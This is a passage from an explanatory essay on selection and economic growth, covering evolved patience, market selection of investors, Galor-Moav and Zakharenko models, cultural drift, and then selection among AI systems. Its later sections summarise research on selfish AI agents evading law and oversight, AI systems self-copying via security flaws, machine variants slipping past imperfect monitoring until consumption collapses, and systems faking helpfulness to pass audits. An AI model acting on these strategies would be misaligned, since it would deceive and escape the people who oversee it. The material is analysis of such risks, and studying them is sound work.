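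If ability lies mainly in accumulated culture, one very intelligent machine adds less than a large, well-connected population of machines. Growth could still be fast, because firms can build machines much faster than people raise children, and one machine can pass on a skill to another without years of teaching. Hanson expects AI to improve through an economy of machines instead of a single self-improving system, and still forecasts very fast growth. The case for slow growth also requires that factories, energy or experiments would hold back even a large population of machines.

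Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends the importance of individual minds. He argues that humanity could not use its gains from farming, writing and science to build better brains. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own software and buy more hardware, so it should grow much faster than human civilisation. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the speed-up in Hanson's model, which has machines that do human work but none smarter than any person.

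Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had quickly stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they evolved to be more efficient, because a smaller brain could have done the same work with less food. They grew instead, so improvements in how brains worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is a good argument against the claim that small gains in intelligence always need enormous increases in hardware. It does not show how much technology a better brain produces, because evolution selects for surviving offspring, and a larger brain may have helped partly by making people better at learning from others.

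Yudkowsky acknowledges this difficulty. Humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but humans are also more numerous and have language and writing. If those advantages explain part of the difference, the greater intelligence of each person cannot also explain that part.

He also doubts that human groups make good use of their numbers. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The group played far better than its best member would have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the other side's discussions, which weakens the example considerably. Kasparov had also studied a long record of other people's games, so the game did not test a lone mind against accumulated culture.

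Science is a more important case. Yudkowsky's impression is that scientific progress has stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists has risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues measured the same pattern in several industries and attribute it to ideas getting harder to find. Yudkowsky suspects that people are also bad at working together in large numbers, for reasons that include slow communication, loyalty to old theories and poorly directed funding. If so, machines that could copy skills and partly finished thoughts directly might gain much more from numbers than human scientists do. But he also considers it possible that discoveries have to come one after another, in which case a larger population of machines would run into the same limit.

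His argument about coordination therefore supports large populations of machines as much as it supports smarter ones. The remaining disagreement is about how well more machines can substitute for smarter ones, which Tadepalli's model treats as the difference between efficiency and capability. Researchers could test this by giving the same amount of computing to one strong AI system and to a group of weaker ones that share a record of their work, then comparing their results over weeks on problems that neither could solve at the start.

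## Selection of preferences and norms

Selection can change people's preferences as well as the tools and techniques they use. Some preferences become more common because the people who hold them leave more descendants, wealth or imitators than others do. Most growth models leave this out and treat savers' patience and parents' desire for children as fixed. Because saving and family size both affect growth, a change in preferences can speed growth up or slow it down. Fast growth can also change which preferences spread.

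### Patience as an inherited trait

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate. To someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year, a benefit 23 years from now is worth half as much as the same benefit today. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) recounts the economist Irving Fisher's argument that people discount the future partly because they may die before a reward arrives. But parents also save for their descendants, and natural selection might affect how much they save.

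*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) studies an economy whose population grows to the largest size its environment can support. In the long run, only people with the fittest preferences remain, and they act as if every future generation mattered as much as their own. They follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain. In the Solow example where output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, the golden-rule saving rate is one third. Each worker can then consume 1.57 units a year forever, compared with 1.52 at a saving rate of 24 percent and 1.47 at 48 percent.

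*Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) explains that the discount rate in this model reflects long-run population growth. Hansson and Stuart estimate the rate at between zero and a few percent a year, based on European population growth since 1500. Collins objects that Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, and suggests that risks shared by a whole population may be part of the reason. Hansson and Stuart also propose that harsh climates select for hard work and saving, which might explain why regions with cold winters escaped poverty first. But their harsh regions are thinly populated, and in a Malthusian economy advanced technology is associated with dense populations.

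Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, instead calculated that the long-term interest rate should be ln 2 per generation, or about 2 percent a year, and that young adults should discount the future faster. The factor of two arises because a child carries only half of each parent's genes, so a parent's sacrifice has to bring the child twice what the parent gives up. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, credits this factor to Hansson and Stuart, although they concluded that people would not discount future generations at all. He notes that the factor fits historical interest rates. This is weak support, since many other theories also predict rates of a few percent.

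### Which investors end up with the wealth

Markets can select for preferences much faster than reproduction can, because wealth moves between investors every day. Suppose two investors repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The cautious one puts 60 percent of her money on heads and 40 percent on tails, while the bold one puts 80 percent on heads and 20 percent on tails. The bold investor has the higher average return, 12 percent a round against 4 percent, but that average comes from a few very long winning streaks. Her wealth typically shrinks by 8 percent a round, because a 60 percent gain does not make up for a 60 percent loss. The cautious investor's wealth typically grows by 2 percent a round, and after 50 rounds she is usually almost 190 times as rich as the bold investor.

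In a real market the odds change as investors trade, but they change equally for both investors, so the ratio of their fortunes evolves in the same way. Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed this kind of selection in 1992, and their *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) explains that an investor who saves at the highest rate and bets in proportion to the true probabilities eventually owns everything. An investor with poorer judgement can compensate by saving more. In the coin example, the bold investor would keep up with the cautious one if she reinvested 94 percent of her wealth each round and the cautious one reinvested only 85 percent.

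Later work narrowed the result. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs if markets are complete, so that people can trade claims on every possible event. If markets are incomplete, well-informed investors can lose. Optimists may push asset prices so high that well-informed investors choose to consume more and save less, so their share of wealth shrinks.

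That theorem also assumes that the economy does not grow without limit. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, found that in a growing economy survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If a measures this and p is the discount rate, the investors who survive, among those with correct beliefs, are the ones with the lowest value of

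p + a·g

where g is the growth rate. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reports a similar index. When a is 1, people value each percentage gain in consumption equally, and when it is 2 they lose interest in further gains more quickly.

Suppose some investors have a p of 1 percent and an a of 2, while others have a p of 3 percent and an a of 1. If the economy grows by 1 percent a year, their scores are 3 and 4, and the patient investors win because the lower score wins. If it grows by 30 percent, the scores are 61 and 33, and the less patient investors win. The two groups tie at 2 percent growth, which is close to the modern rate. Two centuries of selection in slowly growing economies may therefore be weak evidence about who would own a fast-growing one.

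### Evolved patience and the supply of capital

The expression p + a·g is also central to Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*. Technology determines which investments are possible, but people have to be willing to pay for them, and he argues that evolution has largely fixed how willing they are. The model has three main equations:

r = p + a·g

r = i·A

g + n = s·A

Here g is growth in consumption per person, n is population growth, r is the return investors receive, and s is the share of capital used to make more capital. A is the total return on the worst investment anyone makes, including benefits to other people, and i is the fraction of that return the investor keeps. The first equation gives the return savers demand, the second gives the return they receive, and the third gives the economy's growth rate when people reinvest a share s of its capital.

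Combining the first two equations gives A = (p + a·g)/i. Putting this into the third and solving for g gives

g = (s·p − i·n) / (i − a·s)

Hanson sets p at 3 percent, equivalent to the factor of two over a 23-year generation, and a at 1. For 1995 he uses population growth of 1.4 percent and assumes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors keep half of the total return. With s at 34 percent, growth is (1.02 − 0.70)/0.16, or 2 percent a year, as it should be. The formula for g in the online repost of the essay wrongly gives 3.4 percent, which is the growth of total consumption, including population growth.

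The table keeps his other values fixed and raises s.

| Share reinvested, s | Growth per person, g | Investors' return, r | Return on the worst investment, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 40% | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 45% | 13% | 16% | 32% |
| 48% | 37% | 40% | 80% |
| 49% | 77% | 80% | 160% |

For a long time, better technology mostly raises saving and leaves returns almost unchanged. Once the saving rate s gets close to i/a, which is 50 percent here, people can hardly save more, so better technology raises returns and growth instead. Hanson calls these the slow and fast growth modes.

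He derives three conditions for very fast growth. The fraction of the total return that investors keep must be less than a, so when a is 1, investment must on balance benefit everyone else. Saving must be close to i/a, and the return on the worst investment must become very large. If the first condition failed because investors gained 1.2 times the total return by harming others, growth per person could never exceed 6.6 percent, even if people reinvested everything. Population growth also has to stay below about 3 percent a year, roughly twice its rate at the time.

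The condition on the worst investment is the most demanding. A technology that makes a few projects extremely profitable adds little to growth in this model, because investors race to be first. Each project starts as soon as it can pay the market return, and the race uses up the extra profit that waiting would have brought. Microsoft's control of the operating system market was very valuable, for example, but many firms had spent money trying to win it. Free electricity generation would not be enough either, since consumers pay mostly for delivery. Machine labour is a better candidate than most technologies because almost every project uses labour, but other scarce inputs could still keep the worst project's return low.

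To estimate when the fast mode might begin, Hanson calculated s/i for past dates. This ratio rose from 34 percent in 1825 to 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995, a trend that would reach 100 percent around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that this was an extrapolation from three usable data points, and that people might have saved more simply because saving had become safer. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and did not expect the trend to stay linear.

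Hanson calculated s/i as (g + n)/(p + a·g) rather than measuring it from data on saving, so its rise only reflects the rise in growth. With world output growing by about 3 percent a year and population by about 1 percent, the same calculation now gives 60 percent, which is lower than in 1995. The date of 2150 therefore deserves little weight. The conditions for fast growth are more useful, although they too assume that p and a keep their evolved values.

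### How fast growth sorts owners

Fast growth could quickly move wealth towards people with unusual preferences. Suppose two families start equally rich, but one reinvests 90 percent of its returns and the other reinvests 50 percent. With returns of 5 percent a year, compounded continuously, the thriftier family is about 1.5 times as rich as the other after 20 years. With returns of 30 percent, it is about 11 times as rich. If thrifty families start with a tenth of all wealth, after 20 years they own 14 percent at the lower return and 55 percent at the higher one.

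This example assumes that families reinvest a fixed fraction of their returns, perhaps out of habit. In Hanson's equations, a family's wealth instead grows at (r − p)/a. If a is 1 for everybody, families with discount rates of 1 and 3 percent diverge by 2 points a year whether the return is 5 percent or 30 percent. Fast growth therefore speeds up selection for a low a but not for patience, so a growth explosion would probably favor people who still want more when they are already very rich. With p at 3 percent for both, a family with an a of 1 ends up 1.2 times as rich as a family with an a of 2 after 20 years of 5 percent returns, and 15 times as rich after 20 years of 30 percent returns.

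Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* predicted that more patient owners would win in the long run. He argued that the factor of two per generation should matter less as people pass on information in ways other than sexual reproduction. A foundation or a firm, for example, can last for centuries without dividing its wealth among heirs. Greater patience would raise growth in a slow economy. If A stayed at 10 percent and investors kept half of it, cutting p from 3 to 2 percent would raise growth per person from 2 to 3 percent. One more point would make little difference in an economy already growing at 37 percent.

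Such sorting depends on secure property rights. Wealth taxes, spendthrift heirs and asset seizures by governments could all undo it, and a transition fast enough to make the sorting dramatic might also lead voters to demand wealth taxes.

### Parents who educate their children

Before industrialisation, selection worked mainly through the number of children who survived. *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav, 2002) argues that this selection eventually caused the Industrial Revolution. In its model, people inherit a preference for either the quantity or the quality of their children, where quality means education and earning power. Parents first work enough to subsist, then spend their remaining time on children, up to a fixed share of their total time.

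Suppose a child takes 10 percent of a parent's time to raise, or 12 percent with some education, and that education raises earnings by 10 percent. For simplicity, each child in the model has one parent. An uneducated parent who has to work 90 percent of the time to subsist can raise one child. An educated parent needs to work only 82 percent of the time and can raise 1.5 educated children. Among the poor, families that prefer quality therefore grow faster. If everyone became rich enough to spend 30 percent of their time on children, quantity types would have 3 children and quality types 2.5, so the advantage would reverse.

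As quality types multiply, education rises and technology improves faster. Faster progress makes education more valuable, and eventually even quantity types start to educate their children. Incomes then take off and birth rates fall. In Kremer's model the take-off depends on the size of the population, but Galor and Moav attribute it to the population's composition. They argue that earlier bursts of invention faded because too few people valued education enough to sustain them. Although selection now favours quantity types, they expect modern growth to continue because rapid technical progress keeps education worthwhile, provided that quantity types care about education at least a little.

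Galor and Moav conceded that their hypothesis was hard to confirm with historical data. They noted that the number and size of European universities had grown much faster than population since the eleventh century, and cited Danish twin studies in which genes explained just over a quarter of the variation in family size. These observations are consistent with the theory, but universities could also have spread because of religion, government or trade.

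*The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, by Galor and Klemp, tested a central prediction with genealogies of settlers in Quebec from 1608 to 1800. People with an intermediate level of fecundity (a predisposition to have children), below the median, had the most descendants in the long run. Very fecund parents apparently had too many children to invest enough in each one. Brown University (2019), where Galor is a professor, presented the work as support for the 2002 theory. It is good evidence that having fewer children could leave more descendants. But a colony with plenty of land is an odd place to test a theory of Malthusian pressure, and the result does not show that parents passed on a taste for education.

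Inheritance is the least well-supported part of the argument that selection shapes preferences. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used two centuries of Icelandic genealogies and found the same trade-off, with each additional sibling shortening a person's life on average. However, parents affected their children's reproductive success mainly through resources and care, not genes. Another study of Quebec, *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome*, found that the number of a settler's children who were likely to have families of their own predicted the settler's number of descendants for many generations. This fits the idea that surviving, successful children matter more than births, but it does not separate the effect of inherited preferences from that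 of inherited property, such as farms.

Human genes have continued to evolve. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) report in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* that selection changed the frequency of many genetic variants. This finding makes Galor and Moav's general assumption more plausible, but it is far from showing that genes for valuing education spread before the Industrial Revolution. Parents could also have passed on this preference by example, and the model would work in much the same way.

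### Winning followers instead of having children

If preferences spread by example, people can pass them on without having children. Zakharenko (2014), in *Endogenous Growth and Demographic Transition in a model of Cultural Transmission*, uses this to explain why birth rates fell as technology took off. In his model, a newborn adopts the parents' culture with probability 1 − q. Otherwise the child looks at many possible role models and tends to choose one who produces a lot of knowledge. The rate at which people adopt a particular culture, relative to its size, is

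(1 − q)·b + q·h·(B/H)

where b and h are the culture's own birth rate and knowledge per person, and B and H are the averages for the whole population.

Suppose the average culture has three births in a given period, while a rival has four but produces half as much knowledge. If q is 10 percent, the rival gains 3.75 members for every three that the average culture gains. If q is 60 percent, it gains 2.5. The two gain equally when q is 40 percent.

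Zakharenko assumes that q rises with population, because people in a crowded world meet more strangers. While communities are isolated, cultures spread by putting all their spare energy into children, and technology improves slowly as a by-product. Once q is high enough, cultures that produce knowledge spread instead, because they attract other people's children. Technology then improves faster, people live longer and birth rates fall. Growth eventually stops because he assumes a maximum level of technology, on the grounds that energy production cannot grow exponentially for ever.

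He cites evidence on exposure to outside ideas. Birth rates fell in Brazilian communities after television began to show programmes about small families. In rural Nepal, people who had lived near a school, market or bus stop as children were more likely to use contraception as adults, even after researchers allowed for whether they had attended school. Fertility in Eastern Europe began to fall sharply around 1987, as contact with the West increased and several years before wages and pensions changed much. The Amish, a religious community in the United States that keeps apart from its neighbours, had 7.7 children per woman.

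All this supports the claim that outside contact lowers fertility, but it is much weaker evidence about why people produce knowledge. Zakharenko supposes that they want followers, and he cites Joel Mokyr's remark that leading scientists of the industrial era usually wanted credit instead of profit. But a scientist can want credit for a discovery without wanting strangers to adopt his way of life. The model also makes contact depend only on population, although printing, roads and television can increase contact without population growth.

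Zakharenko criticises Galor and Moav for letting selection act on the desire for children but not on the desire to consume. If consumption does not help a lineage to spread, selection should eliminate the taste for it. Galor and Moav reply that consumption above subsistence helps parents work and survive famine or disease, but do not build this into their equations. The criticism also applies to most growth models, including Hanson's, which assume that savers want to consume.

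### Cultural drift

Zakharenko's low-fertility cultures are successful because they spread. Hanson has argued since about 2024 that many modern norms, including those behind low fertility, are leading rich societies towards decline, a process he calls cultural drift. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says he came to the subject through growth theory, in which innovation slows to a stop if population keeps shrinking. This result follows from idea production functions in which progress requires ever more researchers, but it would no longer hold if machines did the research.

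Hanson compares selection to steering a car. Staying on the road depends on how fast the road bends, how much the car wanders, and how quickly and strongly the driver can correct. For selection to work on cultures, he says, there must be many of them, bad customs must have serious consequences, the environment must change slowly, and customs must not change too much at random. He believes all four conditions have worsened since 1700.

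| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One to two hundred nations, with a shared global elite culture |
| Cost of a bad custom | Famine, defeat or absorption by neighbours | Small, because societies are rich, healthy and mostly at peace |
| Doubling time of the economy | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
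| Deliberate change in norms | Rare | Common since about 1900, often led by young people |

In a simple model, the effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose the best custom shifts by v each year, and selection closes a fraction k·V of the gap between the average custom and the best, where V measures the variety of customs and k the strength of selection. The gap then settles at v/(k·V). If the best custom shifts 50 times as fast, the gap becomes 50 times as wide, or 200 times as wide if variety and the strength of selection also each fall by half.

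The calculation leaves out deliberate adaptation. People who notice that a custom has become harmful can change it before their society collapses. Hanson grants that they try, but he doubts that youth movements and other campaigns choose causes that will help a society last. He also thinks that selection between groups matters more than selection within them. He says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones, although innovations spread more easily inside a large firm. He gives no figures for this, and he has no measured index of cultural variety. Differences in food and music are unimportant for survival, but how much variety remains in marriage, religion and government depends on how one weighs the differences in each.

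Some of the changes may come from what biologists would call selection at a lower level, rather than from drift. Workers who avoid effort, or parents who prefer leisure to another child, are following their own interests at the group's expense. Such changes would need different remedies, such as better incentives within the group.

### What "adaptive" means

A commenter on one of Hanson's essays objected that he never defines "adaptive". If it means a culture spreads successfully, premodern cultures were not adaptive, since modern culture replaced them. Hanson replied that biology has a definition that does not depend on DNA, and linked to several versions written by a chatbot. In one, a trait is adaptive if it makes the lineage that carries it more common over time. By that standard, the global elite culture was highly adaptive in the twentieth century, as another commenter observed, and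 would become maladaptive only if its share later fell.

The objection is fair, but it does not defeat the argument. Hanson needs to specify what he is counting and over what period, because a norm can gain adherents for a century and still reduce the number of people available to hold it. He is clearer in the interview, where he calls a culture adaptive if it grows and leaves descendant cultures, and maladaptive if it shrinks and disappears.

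A stronger objection is that low-fertility cultures could last indefinitely by converting other people's children. Zakharenko's equation shows how this could happen, but also why it has a limit: conversion moves people between cultures without increasing the total population. If nearly everybody adopted a culture with too few births to replace its members, there would soon be nobody left to convert. Such a culture can last only alongside groups that have many children and lose many of them to conversion.

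Hanson names the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) as candidates for eventual dominance because they double in number about every 20 years. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says grew at that pace for three centuries before they took over the Roman Empire. There are about 400,000 Amish. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would number about 400 million in 200 years and reach 8 billion in almost 290. If the rest of the world's population halved every 50 years, the Amish would outnumber it after about 200 years.

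These growth rates already account for people who leave. A population that doubles every 20 years grows 2.8-fold in a 30-year generation, so growth would stop only if about two thirds of the children who now stay left instead. This could happen, because most Amish no longer farm, and a much larger community would depend on industry and outside contact, which in Zakharenko's model makes people more open to other cultures. But the groups that lose the fewest children grow fastest, so selection favours those best at resisting conversion. Hanson calls fertility a slow selector that decides the outcome in the long run. He also expects the Amish and Haredim to become rich, merge into a wider culture and drift too, so by his account their dominance would be temporary.

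### Low wages and renewed selection

Hanson thinks AI could bring selection back sooner. In *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), he argues that competition between firms has kept business practices adaptive, while people have used their growing wealth to protect love, friendship, parenting and government from similar pressure. If wages fell to the cost of running a machine, as they do in his growth model, workers would have no surplus to spend on harmful customs. A machine that earns 5 percent more than its running costs cannot keep a habit that wastes a tenth of its working time, whereas a person who earns 20 times subsistence can afford many such habits.

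This would restore only one of Hanson's four conditions. Low wages make mistakes costly, but they do not create variety. If most machine workers were copies of a few models, they might all share the same harmful norm. The environment would also change faster than ever if the economy doubled every year or two. Hanson has written elsewhere that AI able to replace people in most jobs would probably still suffer from cultural drift. The two statements are compatible if competition constrains how machines work but leaves them with widely shared moral and political norms that no single firm can change.

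Competition also does not reliably reward the best practices. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because they keep too little in reserve. Firms that keep larger reserves can survive indefinitely, so after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximise profits. Blume and Easley also found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because prices change as capital moves between them.

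Renewed selection might also have little effect on human customs. People who lived on income from capital would not face subsistence wages, so their norms about marriage and children could keep drifting while the machines' norms adapted. Selection would act on these people mainly through their wealth, favouring owners who kept reinvesting, regardless of their other beliefs.

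## Selection among machines

Selection could also act on the machines themselves. Once machines help make other machines, the programs and designs that spread fastest become more common, whether or not anybody chose them for that reason. This matters for growth because a machine can spread by putting more of its output into new machines, which leaves less for people to consume.

### What could compete

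*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. The conditions are variation, some form of copying, and differential success, which match the ingredients of cultural evolution. None of them requires genes, so they could hold for several parts of a machine economy.

| What competes | Copying | Variation | Differential success |
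|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Exact and almost free | Retraining, new instructions, occasional errors | Companies run more copies of some programs |
| Designs for chips and robots | Factories build many units from one file | Engineers and AI systems revise the file | Some designs sell better |
| Firms | Rough, as rivals imitate what works | Different strategies and internal rules | Some firms expand and others go bankrupt |
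| Ideas passed between AI systems | Shared notes, instructions and training data | Systems reword and combine what they receive | Systems reuse some ideas more than others |

Software meets the conditions most clearly. Firms meet them least clearly, because a successful firm usually gets bigger instead of producing similar firms.

Even a small advantage can be decisive if it lasts. Suppose one copy in a million of a program is a variant that leaves 10 percent more successors per generation than the original. The variant becomes as common as the original after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1), or about 145 generations. For the first 96 of these, it makes up less than 1 percent of all copies, so people could easily overlook it. If a generation is a yearly round of training and release, 145 generations take 145 years, but if programs copy and modify themselves every week, they take less than three. With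 an advantage of 1 percent, the variant would need almost 1,400 generations. The calculation assumes that the advantage never changes, which is doubtful when developers release new models every few months.

### Breeding or natural selection

Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the behaviour is intentional. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they may earn more, and competitors may copy them. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies delegate more decisions and check fewer of them, until people have little influence over which systems spread. But agents that break the law expose their owners to fines and lost customers, so they will not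 always earn more.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions without being much like natural selection in the wild. Farm animals vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, but farmers decide which ones breed and often prefer docile ones. AI developers likewise choose which systems to copy. They also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection works mainly through small changes within separate lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they competed and reproduced without human supervision.

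The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call these two situations the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says he thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry that even breeding could go wrong. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they point out that animal breeding made animals easier to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which also makes a system better at deceiving people. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws, though they accept that this ability did not evolve.

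People still decide which systems to train and run, so the breeder scenario describes the present better. But breeding gives people what they want only if they select for the right traits.

### An experiment in breeding AI agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how a population of AI agents can develop a trait that nobody rewarded. They gave groups of 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all ran the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 unit per token (roughly a word fragment) written.

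When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results. In a control condition without payments, the researchers removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

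| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

An agent needed 80 percent accuracy to break even in the first market and could write at most 100 tokens per answer in the second. As a result, the average agent initially lost more than 200 units a round in each market. Accuracy did not affect earnings in the second market, but it collapsed because the model calculates badly when it cannot write out its working. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all surviving agents descended from a single founder.

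Rewriting alone seems to have made the instructions more careful. In the control condition, it raised accuracy by 29 points, though with only ten runs this could be chance. About half of the improvement in the first market might therefore not have come from selection. The collapse in the second market is better evidence for the effect of selection, which had to overcome any tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy.

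The experiment used one model and one type of task. Its second market paid for wrong answers, which customers would not do if they checked their purchases. But customers cannot check everything they buy, and most want AI to be cheap.

### Ely and Szentes's model

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether market prices could keep self-promoting machines under control. In their model, machines and a fixed supply of electricity produce output, and the machines' software determines how much of that output becomes new machines. A machine of type h puts the first h units of its output into new machines and the rest into goods for people. It also copies its software onto every machine it makes. Each machine lasts for one period, so a machine with h = 1 exactly replaces itself.

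Suppose that H machines and E units of electricity produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output, and that there are 100 units of electricity. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces the machines and people consume the other half, which is the most they can consume permanently. With 300 machines, output is 50% higher, at 300, but all of it goes into replacing machines, so people consume nothing.

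If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, prices can prevent this. The price of any machine with an h above 1 can fall to zero. A firm that ran such a machine would then get too few consumption goods to pay for the machine's electricity, so the firm leaves it switched off.

If buyers know nothing about the software, every machine gets the same amount of electricity. A variant with an h of 1.01 then grows by 1 percent per generation, while normal machines only replace themselves. Variants can disrupt every outcome except the one with zero consumption, where each machine produces just one unit, so no software can make more than one copy of itself.

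In the intermediate case, buyers see how many machines a firm produced, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. Ely and Szentes prove that zero consumption is still the only stable outcome, however small *a* is.

The proof depends on very small deviations. If a is 0.1, normal machines produce readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A variant that makes 1.01 copies exposes itself only if its reading is above 1.1, and that requires an error of more than 0.09. If errors of that size are rare, the variant almost always passes as normal. In the worst case for the variant, buyers scrap all the offspring of exposed machines. It still grows each generation by a factor of

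h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. This factor is 1 when h is 1. As h rises above 1, the factor initially changes at a rate of 1 − g(a), where g(a) is the probability density of the largest possible error. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it falls to zero at the edge of its range. The rate is then 1, and some small deviation always pays.

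The table shows this for two distributions of errors, both with a = 0.1. In the middle columns, the density is highest at zero and falls linearly to zero at 0.1. In the right-hand columns, all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely.

| Extra copies | Chance of exposure, large errors rare | Growth per generation | Chance of exposure, all errors equally likely | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
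| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% | 25% | −21% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% | 10% | −8.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% | 5% | −4.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% | 0.5% | −0.4% |

In the middle columns, a variant with half as many extra copies has half the reproductive advantage but only a quarter of the risk of exposure. The advantage is therefore larger than the risk for small enough deviations.

### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

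The right-hand columns show that the result can fail if large errors are as common as small ones. Advantage and risk then shrink at the same rate, and if a is below one half, every variant dies out as long as buyers scrap the machines they catch. Real measurement errors probably become rarer as they get larger, so Ely and Szentes's assumption is reasonable, but the theorem does not cover every kind of imperfect monitoring.

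It also gives no indication of speed. In the middle columns, the fastest-growing variant gains about 0.5 percent per generation, so it would take about 2,800 generations to go from one in a million to equality with normal machines. If errors were at most 1 percent instead of 10, it would take about 276,000. Better monitoring cannot make the efficient outcome stable in the model, but it can delay the takeover so much that other events would almost certainly intervene. (If buyers did not scrap every exposed machine, variants would spread faster.)

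Machines in the model pass on their own software, and people cannot edit it. Companies today usually install software from a master copy, so an error in one machine does not spread to the next generation. They can also compare two copies of a program bit by bit without understanding either. In the middle columns, an inspection that caught one in 200 altered machines each generation, however small the change, would stop every variant. But companies could not use a master copy to check machines that keep learning after delivery, or AI systems that train their own successors, because these are supposed to change.

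The model has no laws or government. People would notice consumption falling and could ration electricity, which they still control in the model. Ely and Szentes do not simulate the path from one equilibrium to the other, so they do not show how much time people would have to respond. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* publicised the paper's abstract in October 2023. There seems to be no version later than January 2024 and no published reply to the theorem.

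### When helping people helps a machine to spread

Selection could also favour useful machines if people reward them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share software and so can all fail together. In each generation, a shared failure occurs with probability p. Otherwise, a system can serve people, which uses a fraction c of the resources it could have used to make copies. After a failure, people restore a system with probability s if it served them and 1 − s if it did not.

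Serving people is then a form of insurance. It slows a family's growth in normal times but makes recovery more likely. If people offer no other rewards, selection favours a family that serves people a fraction f of the time:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + x)/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a value below zero, f is zero, and if it gives a value above one, f is one. The last term, x, is the family's ability to restore itself relative to what people can do for it.

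Suppose p is 10 percent and c is 20 percent. If people identify helpful systems 98 percent of the time and AI cannot restore itself, f is 48 percent. If they are right only 80 percent of the time, f falls to 20 percent. If they are right 98 percent of the time but AI is half as good at restoring itself as people are, f falls to 1 percent. In Lo and Zhao's simulations with the same p and c, the human population eventually declines if f is below 32 percent.

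The outcome can depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations, people's ability to restore AI grows with the human population. Early failures slow the growth of the AI population and give people time to become numerous enough to make helpfulness worthwhile. People succeeded within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs.

In the model, laws and audits could also backfire. Suppose regulators reduce the copying of systems they judge unhelpful. They misjudge one system in ten, except that systems faking helpfulness always pass. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, and faking it reduces growth by 15 percent. A penalty of 10 percent is too weak to change the outcome, and one of 30 percent favours systems that really help. A penalty of 90 percent favours fakes, because honest systems sometimes suffer it by mistake. The assumption that fakes always pass is extreme, but a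 penalty does work better when the test is hard to cheat.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the values of p, c or x. The condition on x is still informative, because machines build and repair other machines in the machine economies of growth models. In such an economy, x would be high and the incentive to help people would be weak or absent.

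### From human culture to machine culture

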